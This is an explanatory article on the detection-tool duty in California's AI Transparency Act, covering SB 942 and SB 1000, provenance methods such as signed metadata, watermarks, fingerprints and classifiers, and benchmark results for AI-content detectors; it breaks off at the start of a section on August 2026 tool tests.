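# The Tool Duty in California's AI Transparency Act: From AI Detection (SB 942) to Disclosure Verification (SB 1000)

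## What does the California AI Transparency Act cover, and how can a file show that AI made it?

The California AI Transparency Act is a state law about images, video and sound made by generative AI, which is software that has learned from existing material and can produce new content resembling it. The Act places two main duties on the companies behind such software, which it calls "covered providers". They must put a machine-readable mark into what their systems produce, and they must give the public a free tool for checking whether a file came from their own system.

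Legislators wrote the Act with deepfakes in mind. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis for members voting on the latest amendments, describes how a multinational company's Hong Kong office lost $25.6 million after fraudsters staged a video call in which everyone but the victim was fake. It also cites a California middle school where deepfake nude images of 16 eighth-grade students circulated in February 2024. The committee describes the state's plan as labeling all AI content "fake", labeling a large share of real content "real", and showing the labels prominently online. The duties of covered providers fall under the first part, labeling AI content. Large online platforms will have their own duties starting in 2027, and makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders will have theirs starting in 2028.

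Providers' two main duties, the tool and the marks, apply only to image, video and audio content, or a combination of these. They don't cover text, even though the Act's definition of a generative AI system includes software that writes it. If a chatbot writes an essay and draws a picture to go with it, its maker has to mark the picture but not the essay. The law firm Cooley pointed out in October 2024 that the Act would therefore not cover some widely used chatbots.

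The state Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel (the lawyer for a county government) can enforce the Act by suing a violator for civil penalties. The penalty clause does not mention private plaintiffs.

### From the 2024 law to the 2026 rewrite

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the original bill, Senate Bill (SB) 942, on September 19, 2024. Its author was Josh Becker, a state senator from Menlo Park. The California Business and Professions Code's *AI Transparency Act* (2024) set January 1, 2026 as the day on which the duties would begin. They did not begin then. Assembly Bill (AB) 853, which Newsom approved on October 13, 2025, moved the date to August 2, 2026 and added the duties for platforms and device makers. (The Office of Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) puts the start a day earlier, but August 2 is the date in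 the statute.)

By then a rewrite was well under way. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis from April, already covers most of the changes in SB 1000, a second bill by Becker. In June, the Assembly committee's analysis still described SB 1000 as an update that would come before the August start, but Newsom did not approve it until September 30, 2026. That same day, the Secretary of State filed it as Chapter 861 of the 2026 statutes. The text published by the news organisation CalMatters (2026) includes an urgency clause, which put the bill into effect immediately instead of on the following January 1.

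SB 1000 replaced the 2024 law's "AI detection tool" with a "disclosure verification tool" and extended the Act to providers of every size. The 2024 tool duty was therefore in force for about two months. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a law firm's alert from the day after the signing, told companies that had just complied that they should expect to revisit many of their measures. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) described the change as a way to keep up with evolving technology.

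### Marks for people and marks for software

The 2024 law distinguished two kinds of disclosure. A person can easily perceive, understand or recognise a manifest disclosure, such as a caption in the corner of a picture or a spoken notice at the start of a recording. A latent disclosure, which the statute defines as "present but not manifest", is one that software can read but a viewer does not notice. Providers had to put a latent disclosure in the content and let users add a manifest one.

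SB 1000 dropped the duty to offer the option of a visible disclosure. It also deleted the definitions of "manifest" and "latent", although "latent disclosure" remains the name of the mark that providers must embed. This mark must convey, directly or through a link to a permanent web page, the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier.

OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, can add both visible labels and latent marks to the pictures it makes. It adds the latent marks automatically. Users who want a visible label can ask for one when they request a picture, and OpenAI suggests wording for the request.

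### Four ways to link a file to an AI system

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of a flooded road tunnel and downloads the result. Software might later connect that picture with the system that made it in four ways. Two depend on something in the file, one on something the provider has kept, and one only on how the picture looks.

**Signed metadata.** Metadata is information about a file that accompanies its content. A photo's metadata may include the camera model and when and where the photo was taken. Anyone with the right software can rewrite ordinary metadata, so it proves little by itself. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes an open standard for adding a signature to metadata. The signed records are called Content Credentials, and OpenAI attaches one to every image from ChatGPT.

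C2PA's explainer describes how such a record is made. The generating software first writes statements about where and when the file originated, which tools were used on it, and whether AI was among them. It then computes a cryptographic hash of the content, a short string of characters that will no longer match if anyone changes the content even slightly. Finally, it signs the whole record with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. This produces a digital signature, which the Act defines as a cryptographic method for identifying who attests to the signed information. To check the file, a program confirms the signature with the signer's public key, recomputes the hash, and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers.

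A successful check of the tunnel picture shows that OpenAI signed the record and that nobody has changed the picture or the record since. It does not show whether the record is true, and C2PA says explicitly that its standard does not judge this.

(C2PA's technical name for one of these records is a "manifest", in the sense of a ship's manifest. Under the California statute a C2PA manifest is a latent disclosure, which makes the two vocabularies easy to confuse.)

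Signed metadata can be lost because it is separate from the image itself. A screenshot of the tunnel picture is a new file that shows the same scene but has no record. Uploading the original to a website or converting it to another format can also remove the record.

**Watermarks.** A watermark here means a faint signal in an image's pixels or an audio file's sound that people cannot perceive but a detector made for that watermarking method can. ChatGPT's images contain one called SynthID, which Google DeepMind developed. Because a screenshot copies the pixels, the tunnel picture's watermark may well survive one, even though its Content Credentials do not. Heavy cropping or compression can still remove the watermark.

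A watermark holds much less information than a signed metadata record, and may show little more than that a certain company's system handled the file. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) recommends using both because the metadata supplies the detail and the watermark preserves some signal when the metadata is gone. Not all of OpenAI's output has both, since its audio has a watermark but no Content Credentials, and PDF files from its tools have Content Credentials but no watermark.

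**Record matching.** A provider can also keep a record of what its system has produced and compare any file it later receives with that record. This works even if the file contains no embedded information about its origin. The record could hold a full copy of each output, but a fingerprint, which is a compact summary of how a picture looks, takes up less space. Unlike a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly, so the screenshot of the tunnel would still resemble the entry for the original.

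C2PA's standard uses the same idea to recover lost Content Credentials. If a file has lost its signed record, checking software can use a fingerprint or a watermark to find a copy of the record in online storage. This requires somebody to store information about every output, even those that users regard as private. The method also cannot find a picture that has no stored record, such as one that a user made with a downloaded model on a home computer.

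**Classifiers.** A classifier is an AI model trained on many examples of AI-made and other content to learn patterns that tend to distinguish the two. Given the tunnel picture, it would use the image alone to estimate the likelihood that AI made the picture, perhaps as a percentage. It needs no cooperation from the company whose system produced the file, so it is the only one of the four methods that could work if that company left no mark and kept no record.

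A classifier's result is less certain than a valid signature, which relies on a secret key that outsiders do not have. The classifier infers a file's origin from its appearance, so it can miss an AI-made file or wrongly attribute a file to an AI system, an error called a false positive. A classifier that has learned to recognise AI images in general has a further limitation under the Act, because it may indicate that an AI system made the tunnel picture without indicating whose system it was. OpenAI previewed an image classifier in 2024. Its current public checker searches uploaded files for the company's own embedded signals.

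### Carrying a provider's mark and being made by AI

Checking a file for OpenAI's mark doesn't settle whether AI made it, because the mark can appear on files AI didn't make and be missing from files it did. Much of the difficulty with the tool duty stems from this mismatch.

A file can carry the mark even if AI did not make it in any ordinary sense. Suppose a photographer uploads a genuine photograph of a flooded tunnel to ChatGPT and asks it to blur a licence plate. The edited picture comes back with OpenAI's marks, although a camera recorded a real flood. This is correct, because the Act covers content that a system "created or altered". OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that a signal shows that one of its tools processed the file, but not whether, or to what extent, the tool generated or edited it.

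Someone can exploit this. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a user who treats an AI system "like a copy machine", feeding in a real image and getting it back unchanged except for a new watermark. A checking tool would then correctly report the watermark, but viewers might wrongly conclude that the event was made up. The committee encourages that conclusion by using "fake" as shorthand for what the marks label.

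Camera manufacturers and news organisations also use Content Credentials to document real photographs, so a file that carries them was not necessarily made by AI. A checker has to read the record's contents and see who signed it.

A file that carries no mark may still have been made by AI. The tunnel picture might have come from a different company's system, or from a ChatGPT feature that does not yet apply marks, or someone might have removed its marks. Older files may also lack them. OpenAI began adding Content Credentials to its images in 2024 but announced the SynthID watermark only in May 2026, so a screenshot of a ChatGPT picture from 2025 would normally contain neither. OpenAI's checker therefore reports no conclusion about a file's origin when it finds no mark, which seems the only defensible policy for a tool that looks for marks.

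The Act only requires a covered provider to help users assess whether its own system created or altered a file. Most people would want to know more than that. Someone who receives an alarming picture of a flooded tunnel usually wants to know whether the flood is real, and doesn't know which company's system might have made the picture. OpenAI did not design its checker to recognise other companies' output, and the Act does not require it to. A negative result therefore does not rule out other companies' generators, and a positive result, for the reasons above, does not settle whether the tunnel flooded.

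## What did the 2024 law require the free detection tool to do?

Section 22757.2 of the Business and Professions Code, as enacted in 2024, set six criteria for the free detection tool but did not require a particular technology. A provider could read embedded marks, search its own records, run a classifier, or combine these methods.

### The tool clauses

The main requirement was that the tool "allows a user to assess whether" the provider's system had created or altered the content. "Assess" is weaker than "determine", but summaries of the law tended to omit this distinction. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), a law firm's alert from the day after the duty began, describes a tool that lets users "determine" a file's origin and calls the required tools "effective", though neither word appears in the law's section on the tool.

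"Created or altered" covered both small edits and fully generated content, so the tool could give the same "yes" for a photo in which ChatGPT had blurred a licence plate and for a scene it had invented entirely. The July 2024 version of the bill would have distinguished the two, because it required the tool to show which parts of the content the system had created or altered. Amendments of August 19, 2024 deleted that requirement. The 2024 law also had no exception for small edits such as cropping. SB 1000 later added one.

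The tool had to output any system provenance data it detected in the content, such as the name of the generator, and not just a yes or no. It also had to withhold personal provenance data, meaning provenance data that contains personal information or that someone could reasonably link to a particular user.

The August amendments changed "freely available", which might mean "without restriction", to "at no cost to the user". The tool had to be publicly accessible, but a provider could impose reasonable limits to deal with demonstrable risks to the security or integrity of its AI system. Users had to be able to upload a file or provide a web address for it. Morgan Lewis read this as requiring a tool to accept both, which is probably right, although the word "or" leaves some room for a tool that accepts only one.

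The tool also had to support an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it files and receive results. A newspaper could use the API to check every picture readers send in without staff visiting the provider's website.

Providers had to collect feedback on the tool's "efficacy" and incorporate relevant feedback into "any attempt to improve" it, but they did not have to try to improve it.

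The remaining clauses dealt with privacy. Providers could not collect or retain personal information from the tool's users, except the contact details of people who left feedback and agreed to receive a reply. They could not keep submitted files longer than they needed to comply with the section, and they could not retain any personal provenance data found in those files.

### How the law tied the tool to the marks

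The next section of the code, 22757.3, required the latent disclosure to be "detectable by the covered provider's AI detection tool". A provider that embedded a watermark but kept the only working detector to itself would have broken the law.

SB 942 largely turned earlier voluntary commitments into legal duties. At the White House in July 2023, seven AI companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, voluntarily committed to mark their audio and visual content and to develop tools or APIs for recognising their own systems' output. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted those commitments in its April 2024 analysis of the bill. SB 942 let providers choose the type of mark, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection remarked in June 2024 that the bill "very carefully avoids the term 'watermark'".

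The two duties did not cover the same files, however. Providers had to mark content "created by" their systems, while the tool had to cover content "created or altered" by them. On a strict reading, the photograph with the blurred licence plate needed no mark, but the tool still had to let a user find out that the system had altered it. The difference may just be loose drafting, since the mark had to name the system that "created or altered" the content.

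### Two readings of "assess whether"

Suppose an AI system makes a picture of a flooded tunnel, and someone takes a screenshot of it and compresses the screenshot heavily. The signed metadata and the watermark are both lost. A user then uploads the compressed screenshot to the detection tool of the company whose system made the picture.

On a narrow reading of the law, the tool only had to look for the provider's own marks, and the provider complied even if the tool reported finding none. On a broad reading, the tool also had to help the user recognise the provider's output after the marks were gone. Even the broad reading did not require a classifier, because a provider could compare the upload with stored fingerprints of its past output.

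The law required a mark that the tool could detect, which is good evidence for the narrow reading that the tool's job was to detect that mark. The word "assess" also fits this reading, since the tool supplies evidence and the user makes the judgment. The law also required providers to make the marks in their content "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as technically feasible. That requirement would matter less if the tool had to work without the marks.

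Feasibility is, I

 think, the best argument for the narrow reading. The law required the mark to convey its details only so far as was "technically feasible and reasonable", and it qualified the durability of the marks in a similar way. It attached no such qualifier to the tool. That makes sense if the tool only had to read marks that its own maker had designed. On the broad reading, the Legislature would have excused providers from the impossible when they marked a file, and then required them without any excuse to recognise the file once the mark was gone.

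The central criterion supports the broad reading, because whether a system made a picture is a fact about the picture's history that removing a watermark does not change. The duty to output detected provenance data was a separate criterion, so the "assess whether" clause would add little if the tool only had to find marks, and courts usually try not to read one clause of a statute as repeating another. The mismatch between "created" and "created or altered" also supports the broad reading, since a tool limited to marks might find nothing to read in a file that the system had only altered.

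Both sides can find support in the legislative record. Becker told both committees that companies should develop tools that "accurately identify" AI content, "especially when there is no visible disclosure". This sounds broad, but a file with no visible label can still hold a latent one. A September 2024 press release from Becker's office, *Governor Signs Landmark AI Transparency Bill, Empowering Consumers to Identify AI-Generated Content*, presents the tool as an option when "a label isn't readily available". It also says the tool "takes advantage of the manifest and/or latent disclosures", which is close to the narrow reading.

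The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection evidently thought the tool could do more than read embedded marks. It thought providers might succeed where general detectors failed because they knew exactly what marks they had embedded. But it added that an online provider could also keep a record of everything its system produced, perhaps as cryptographic hashes, and check uploads against it, which would work without a mark. The committee presented this record as a help to providers, not a requirement, and a cryptographic hash would not have matched the compressed screenshot.

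On balance, the narrow reading fits the text better, but the broad one was plausible enough to worry a cautious provider. The duty was in force for only about two months, so courts had little time to settle which reading was correct.

### No standard of accuracy

The law did not set a minimum accuracy or a maximum error rate for the tool. A tool that always answered "unknown" would surely have failed to comply, because no one could have used it to assess anything. But the section did not specify whether a tool that recognised 60% of its provider's pictures was good enough, or how many false positives were too many.

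The law also had no rule for inconclusive results. A provider whose tool found no mark could have displayed "not made by our system". No clause dealt specifically with that wording, although failing to find a mark is not enough to establish that the system did not make the content.

Accuracy had been a main subject of debate while the bill was pending. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, supported the marking duty but not the tool, and warned against giving state approval to unreliable software. It cited a commercial detector that had flagged parts of the United States Constitution as probably AI-generated. The Assembly committee agreed that requiring tools was "fraught", but answered that Oakland Privacy's examples mostly concerned text and that SB 942 only required providers to identify their own systems' output. That was a reason to expect better accuracy, but the bill did not require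 any particular level of it.

Industry groups complained that the technology was not ready. TechNet's *SB 942 (Becker)* (2024), a letter the technology trade group sent in June with three other business associations, called watermarking "incredibly unreliable". The letter cited University of Maryland researchers who had broken every watermarking method then available and also inserted fake marks into images, producing false positives. Becker had already replied to the same points in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. He accepted that existing detectors and watermarks were vulnerable, but thought they would still give "a measure of protection" and that their weaknesses were no reason to abandon transparency efforts.

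The amendments of August 19 added the first feasibility qualifier on the information in the mark and delayed the duties until 2026. The tracking site FastDemocracy (2024) lists one more set of amendments, on August 23, before the Assembly passed the bill 73 to 0. The clause allowing providers to limit access to the tool is in the final law but not in the August 19 text, so it was very likely added on August 23.

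The business groups dropped their opposition the next day. They explained in their second letter, TechNet's *SB 942 (Becker)* (2024), that the amendments and the delay had eased their concerns about technical feasibility and the "integrity" of AI systems, a word also used in the access clause. They still expected the bill to require significant investment and, in some cases, innovation. Lawmakers never added a feasibility qualifier to the tool requirement, which suggests that the groups either read the requirement narrowly or thought the extra time would be enough.

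### One provider per tool

Suppose provider A's system made the tunnel picture and A's marks are intact. A user who does not know where the picture came from uploads it to provider B's tool. The tool checks for B's marks, finds none and gives a negative answer. The answer is correct, and B has complied with the law, because B's system did not make the picture. But the user may well conclude that the picture is real.

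B's tool could give this answer even if the file contained a signed record naming A, because nothing required B to look for that record. If the tool did read the record, it would apparently have had to show it, since the duty to output "any" detected system provenance data was not limited to B's own data.

Official descriptions sometimes obscured this limit. In a June 2024 release, *Privacy Committee Approves Groundbreaking AI Transparency Bill*, Senator Josh Becker's office promised a tool for checking "whether content was created by AI", a much broader question than the one in the bill. In August 2026, the news site TechInformed more accurately described the required tool as "narrower than a general detector".

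The tool clause never required companies to detect content made with another platform's AI tools. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee examined in April was already limited to the provider's own system. In a June letter, the industry group TechNet still objected that companies could not reliably detect content made with other platforms' tools.

In Techdirt's *California AI Bill Tells GenAI Startups To Nerd Harder* (July 2024), technology policy specialist Alan Kyle criticised limiting each tool to its own provider's content. He argued that a person with a suspicious file would have to try one provider's tool after another until one gave a positive result, without knowing how accurate each was for pictures, video or sound. He asked whether that would mean checking 5 websites, 15 or 50, and doubted that anyone had worked it out.

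An early version of the bill would have made the search a little easier by requiring providers to register with the California Department of Technology, which would have published a list with a link to each tool. The text that the Assembly privacy committee printed in June 2024 no longer included the registry.

The API requirement offered another way around the problem, because an outside company could build a single website that sent a user's file to every provider's tool and collected the answers. Tom Kemp, who helped draft the bill, predicted in Becker's press release that it would "create an ecosystem of tools and technology". The law did not require anyone to build such a site, and the site could not have covered generators with a million monthly users or fewer, because their makers did not have to offer a tool.

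## How reliably can software recognise AI content that carries no mark?

On the broad reading of the 2024 law, a provider's tool had to help users recognise the provider's output even after the marks were gone. Classifiers and record matching can both work without a mark, and a large provider could probably have used them to recognise most pictures generated entirely by its own system. But both methods have trouble with small edits to real photographs, and both produce some false positives, which matter a good deal in a tool that anyone can use on any file.

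### How a classifier learns

To train an image classifier, developers collect thousands of pictures known to be AI-made and thousands known not to be. The software scores each picture, compares the score with the correct label and adjusts its internal settings to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developers test it on pictures outside the training set. They also choose a threshold score above which the classifier flags a picture as AI-made. A lower threshold catches more AI pictures but also flags more real ones.

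Nobody specifies what the software should look for. It may learn to use visible mistakes, such as a hand with six fingers, but many of the traces it uses are too faint for people to see. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) compares these traces to the noise pattern that a camera's sensor leaves in its photographs. A generator's design and processing steps leave them in the pixels unintentionally. In synthetic speech, similar traces come from the component that turns the system's internal representation into a sound wave. A video classifier can examine single frames, the motion between them, or both.

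Since the traces depend on the generator, a classifier may miss the output of a generator created after the classifier was trained. Many traces are also in a file's fine detail, which compression tends to discard.

### New generators

In *DailyBench*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how well detectors recognise images from recent generators. They took real images from a large public collection, captioned them with software, and used seven generators, including Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT-Image 2, to make new images from the captions. They then ran 16 published detectors and one of their own on the real and generated images.

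Detectors that had scored 91% to 96% on GenImage, an older benchmark whose newest generator dates from 2022, scored 52% to 79% on the new pictures. Each score is the average of the share of AI images the detector flags and the share of real images it does not flag, so guessing would score about 50%.

Results for four of the detectors show how differently they failed:

| Detector | Stable Diffusion 3.5 images flagged | Nano Banana 2 images flagged | GPT-Image 2 images flagged | Real images passed* | Average over all seven generators |
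|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniFD | 2.7% | 0% | 0% | 98.9% | 49.8% |
| LOTA | 92.0% | 90.2% | 95.6% | 8.4% | 49.8% |
| ForgeLens | 0.2% | 0% | 98.9% | 100% | 59.4% |
| DINO-Det | 73.9% | 29.4% | 54.4% | 94.1% | 76.5% |

*In the Stable Diffusion 3.5 test; the other tests gave similar figures.

UniFD and LOTA have the same average, but UniFD labelled nearly everything as real and LOTA labelled nearly everything as AI. ForgeLens detected almost all of GPT-Image 2's pictures and none of Nano Banana 2's. The benchmark has relatively few pictures from these two commercial systems, so the percentages are rough, but differences this large are not due to sampling error.

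Newer training data helped a lot. When Jiang and colleagues retrained the detectors on pictures from a single recent generator, Qwen-Image, one called LTD rose from 56% to 93%, and their own reached 96%. Most of the test pictures came from other generators, so the improvement extended beyond Qwen-Image. But on four older benchmarks of pictures gathered largely from social media and other online sources, the retrained LTD averaged only 60%, and the best detector 85%. A provider that relied on a classifier would have to keep retraining it, and could not assume that a good score on one collection would hold for whatever the public uploads.

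Video results are worse. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tests seven detectors on fake crisis footage from nine generation sources. It measures AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real clip, for which guessing also gives 50%. The seven detectors averaged 51% to 57% on open-source generators and 44% to 54% on closed ones.

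Audio researchers usually report a detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate when the threshold is set so that it wrongly flags the same share of real clips as it misses of fake ones. Lower is better. Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, measured this rate for seven detectors on three collections of speech. AASIST, a widely used detector, had an error rate of 0.8% on ASVspoof 2019, the collection normally used to train it. On the other two, its error rates were 43% and 44%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

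Bigger audio models have done much better. XLS-R-2B had an error rate below 1.5% on all three collections. But these are established research collections, and newer fakes may be harder to detect. *TwinShift* (Hong, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found that detectors still struggled when both the speech generator and the speakers were new to them. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) cites a test in which the AUC of leading audio detectors fell by about half, compared with earlier benchmarks, on deepfakes that circulated in 2024.

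### Compressed and resized files

Files rarely reach a checking tool in their original state. Messaging apps and social networks compress and resize them, and people take screenshots. Jiang and colleagues saved their test images as JPEGs at several quality settings and retested the retrained detectors. LTD still scored 93% at a quality of 75, but 78% at 50. The score of another detector, DDA, fell from 84% on the original files to 57% at quality 50. The team's own detector fell only from 96% to 89%.

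Some newer methods withstand compression even better. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) introduces CuRe, a detector whose accuracy fell only from 92.8% to 90.4% as JPEG quality dropped from 100 to 30. Another detector, GAPL, fell from 91.3% to 74.7%. Shrinking the images to half size barely affected either of them, but the accuracy of an older method, DRCT, was 63% on the smaller images. A classifier can therefore stay accurate under strong compression. But the test images came from AIGIBench, whose newest generator dates from 2024, so CuRe's results do not show that a detector can handle strong compression and a 2026 generator together.

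Compression can also skew tests of detectors. *TextRich* (2026), a benchmark of GPT-Image-2 pictures that contain a lot of text, finds that JPEG compression reduced the best detector's performance more than any other alteration tested. All the AI pictures in the benchmark were originally PNG files, while some of the real ones were JPEGs. A detector could therefore get part of its high score on the original files by detecting signs of JPEG compression rather than signs of AI generation.

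Compression also affected audio detection, where it led to false positives. Ordinary compression did little harm at high bitrates. XLS-R-2B's error rate on one of the three collections stayed at about 1% at 96 kilobits per second but reached 36% at 12. Abdullah and colleagues then compressed the clips with neural codecs, which use a trained network to shrink speech and rebuild it. Across seven such codecs, XLS-R-2B's error rate on the same collection averaged 51%.

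Many speech generators use a neural codec as their last step. XLS-R-2B's developers trained it to treat codec-processed speech as fake, which helps it catch those generators. But phone and messaging services can use the same kind of codec to save bandwidth. Abdullah and colleagues concluded that detectors trained this way are likely to flag genuine recordings merely because they have been compressed.

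### Real pictures with AI-made parts

The 2024 duty covered content that a system had "created or altered", so on the broad reading a provider's tool also had to detect edits. The second half of DailyBench consists of real images in which an AI system removed or replaced an object or filled in a rectangle. The 17 detectors' average accuracy ranged from about 50% to 71%, after correcting for the unequal numbers of real and edited pictures. On pictures edited with one tool, FLUX-Fill, 15 of the 17 scored within five percentage points of guessing. Retraining on Qwen-Image pictures had greatly improved detection of fully generated images, but it left every detector at 63% or below on edited ones.

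*Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025) finds that detectors trained on many generators did well when AI had replaced more than half of the picture but struggled with small changes. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) finds that detectors mostly respond to a faint trace that AI editing leaves across the whole image, rather than to the part that AI invented. A real photograph in which ChatGPT blurred a licence plate is therefore hard for a detector to classify.

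### Why a provider's own output is easier to recognise

The detectors in these tests had to distinguish content from any AI system from everything else. The Act required each provider's tool to identify only content from that provider's own system, which is easier for three reasons.

First, the provider knows which generators it has to recognise. Researchers who study image sources distinguish a closed-set task, where the source must be one of a fixed list of generators, from an open-set task, where it might be new to the software. The tool duty fell between the two. The list of generators to recognise was short and known, but users could upload anything, so the tool also had to reject images from every other generator, including future ones.

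Second, the provider can produce as many training examples as it likes, even before it releases a new model. Outsiders have to wait for the release and then pay for access, which is partly why DailyBench has so few pictures from commercial systems.

The provider's third advantage is access to the model itself, including its parameters (the numbers it learned in training). Some methods run a suspect image backwards through a generator and measure how closely that generator can reproduce it. A close reproduction suggests that the image came from that generator. *IncreFA* (2026) points out that this usually requires the model's parameters, which outsiders can rarely get.

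OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) described a classifier for recognising images from DALL-E 3, then the company's latest image model. In internal tests, an early version caught about 98% of DALL-E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of non-AI images. Compression, cropping and changes in colour saturation had little effect, although some other alterations reduced its accuracy. It was worse at telling DALL-E 3 images from those of other AI models, and flagged 5% to 10% of the latter, which are also false positives for a tool meant to identify its own provider's output.

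In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) give a similar but more tentative estimate. They speculate that a company's private detectors could be about 95% accurate on familiar generators, provided nobody has manipulated the file to evade detection. They say partly edited images are harder to detect, and audio is difficult because languages, accents, voices and recording quality vary so much.

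OpenAI gave research labs and journalism nonprofits access to its classifier, but not the public. *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL-E image*, a case study from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with AI companies, attributes this caution to an earlier text classifier that OpenAI had withdrawn because it missed its accuracy goals. OpenAI's choice to give the public a checker that reads marks doesn't prove that a classifier would fail on its current image models. The 2024 figures don't show that one would succeed either, because they are for a model that OpenAI has since replaced.

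### Matching uploads against a record of past output

A record-matching tool only has to compare an upload's fingerprint, called a perceptual hash, with stored fingerprints, so it doesn't need to learn what AI pictures look like.

*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (Singhi, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, called DinoHash. Older perceptual hashes divide a picture into squares and compare their brightness, so they become less reliable when cropping shifts the squares. DinoHash uses a neural network to describe the picture's content and layout in 768 numbers. It condenses these to 96 numbers and records only whether each is positive or negative, as a one or a zero. Two pictures match if enough of their 96 bits agree.

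The researchers tested DinoHash on a million AI-made images. They imitated a screenshot by cropping each picture by 20% on every side and compressing it heavily, then blurred it or changed its brightness or contrast. DinoHash preserved its bits about 12% better on average than the other hashing and watermarking methods in the test. It would therefore have a fair chance of recognising the compressed screenshot of the flooded tunnel.

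Hashes need little storage. At 96 bits (12 bytes) each, the hashes of a billion pictures would take up 12 gigabytes. But Young and colleagues recommend that a person review possible matches, which requires a small copy of each picture as well as its hash. If each copy took a hypothetical 10 kilobytes, a billion would need about 10 terabytes. Video can take more storage, since the provider may have to keep a hash for every frame and more for the soundtrack. Searching a growing record also takes time. A watermark that only identifies the provider doesn't require an entry for each picture.

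The number of false matches depends on how many bits must agree and how many hashes the provider has stored. Singhi and colleagues assume that each bit in the hashes of two unrelated pictures has an even chance of agreeing. The probability that at least 72 of 96 bits agree by chance is then about one in two million, so a search through a billion stored hashes would turn up nearly 500 false matches for every unrelated upload. If the provider required 80 matching bits, about one unrelated upload in 100 would produce a false match, but the provider would also miss more altered copies of its own pictures.

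Real error rates could well be higher. False positives were too rare to measure, so the researchers calculated their rates from this formula, which assumes that pictures vary as randomly as coin tosses. Real pictures are less random. For example, thousands of people might ask for a picture of a sunset over the same bridge, and a genuine photograph of it could resemble one of the generated images.

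A hash that tolerates small changes cannot reliably distinguish a photograph from a lightly edited copy of it. When ChatGPT blurs a licence plate in a real photograph, the provider stores a hash of the edited version. If someone later uploads the original, the tool will probably report a match, although no AI system altered that file.

Singhi and colleagues warn that a leaked hash might let someone partly reconstruct the prompt behind a picture, and a prompt can contain personal information. They also note that services such as DALL-E must delete user data within 30 days, unless they remove identifying details or need the data for legal or security reasons. A record that expired after a month would be of little use for checking an old picture. They propose encrypting the hashes and comparing them without decrypting them. Several organisations would have to cooperate to read a result. This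 protects users better but requires more computing, which could make a public tool slow.

Matching at scale is possible. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) gives the working example of YouTube's Content ID, which compares videos with a database to find copyrighted material. But copyright owners want YouTube to recognise their work, while people who make private pictures with a chatbot may not want a permanent record of them. Young and colleagues conclude that fingerprints cannot provide high-confidence answers and are best left to investigators who can check matches by hand. A free public tool with an API could hardly have a person check every match.

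### How often a "yes" is right

Even a very accurate tool can give misleading answers if few of the files people upload come from its provider. A hypothetical tool might recognise 98% of its provider's files and wrongly flag 1% of all others. If people upload 1,000 files, of which 100 are the provider's, the tool correctly flags 98 of those and wrongly flags 9 of the other 900. About 92% of its 107 flags are right.

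Now suppose only 10 of the 1,000 files are the provider's. The same tool correctly flags about 10 and wrongly flags about 10 of the other 990, so about half of its flags are right. In general, if *p* is the share of uploads that are the provider's, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The second case may be closer to how people would use a public tool. A newspaper that used the API to check every picture its readers sent in would mostly be checking real photographs. The provider cannot control what people upload, and usually cannot tell how much of it came from its own system.

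The share of flags that are correct also depends on the mix of files uploaded. Suppose 1,000 pictures are uploaded, of which 100 come from DALL-E 3, 400 from other AI models, and 500 from no AI at all. At the rates OpenAI reported in 2024, its classifier would correctly flag 98, but it would also flag 20 to 40 pictures from other AI models and two or three that AI did not make. Between 70% and 81% of its flags would be right. Someone who only wants to know whether AI made a picture might not mind most of these errors, but they are wrong answers for the Act's purpose, which is to establish whether this provider's system made it.

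A provider could raise the threshold for flagging a file. If only 1% of uploads were the provider's own, the hypothetical tool would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% for 90% of its flags to be right. That assumes it still caught 98% of the provider's files, but in practice a stricter threshold would catch fewer. The provider could instead show how strong the evidence is, or add an "inconclusive" answer for middling scores. Either would help users distinguish a near-certain match from one that is as likely to be wrong as right, which they couldn't do if the tool said only "yes". The weak verb "assess" in the 2024 law left room for both options.

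A "no" from the same tool looks very reliable. In the first example, only 2 of its 893 negative answers are for the provider's files. But if compression cut the detection rate to, say, 60%, the tool would miss 40 of the provider's 100 files, and its "no" would look the same to the user. Young and colleagues consider such misses the most damaging errors, because the better a detector's record is, the more readily people believe its mistakes.

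## What did tests of the providers' detection tools find in August 2026?

Two weeks after the duty began, seven of thirteen large AI companies appeared to have no dedicated public detection tool. Among the other six, only one company's tool recognised all of that company's own images in a test. The figures come from Indicator, a publication about online deception, which ran the test with WITNESS, a human rights group specialising in video. Indicator calls it the first comprehensive census and evaluation of such tools. The results were out no later than August 18, when *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* (Gonzalez, 2026) summarised them for compliance officers.

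### What the test covered

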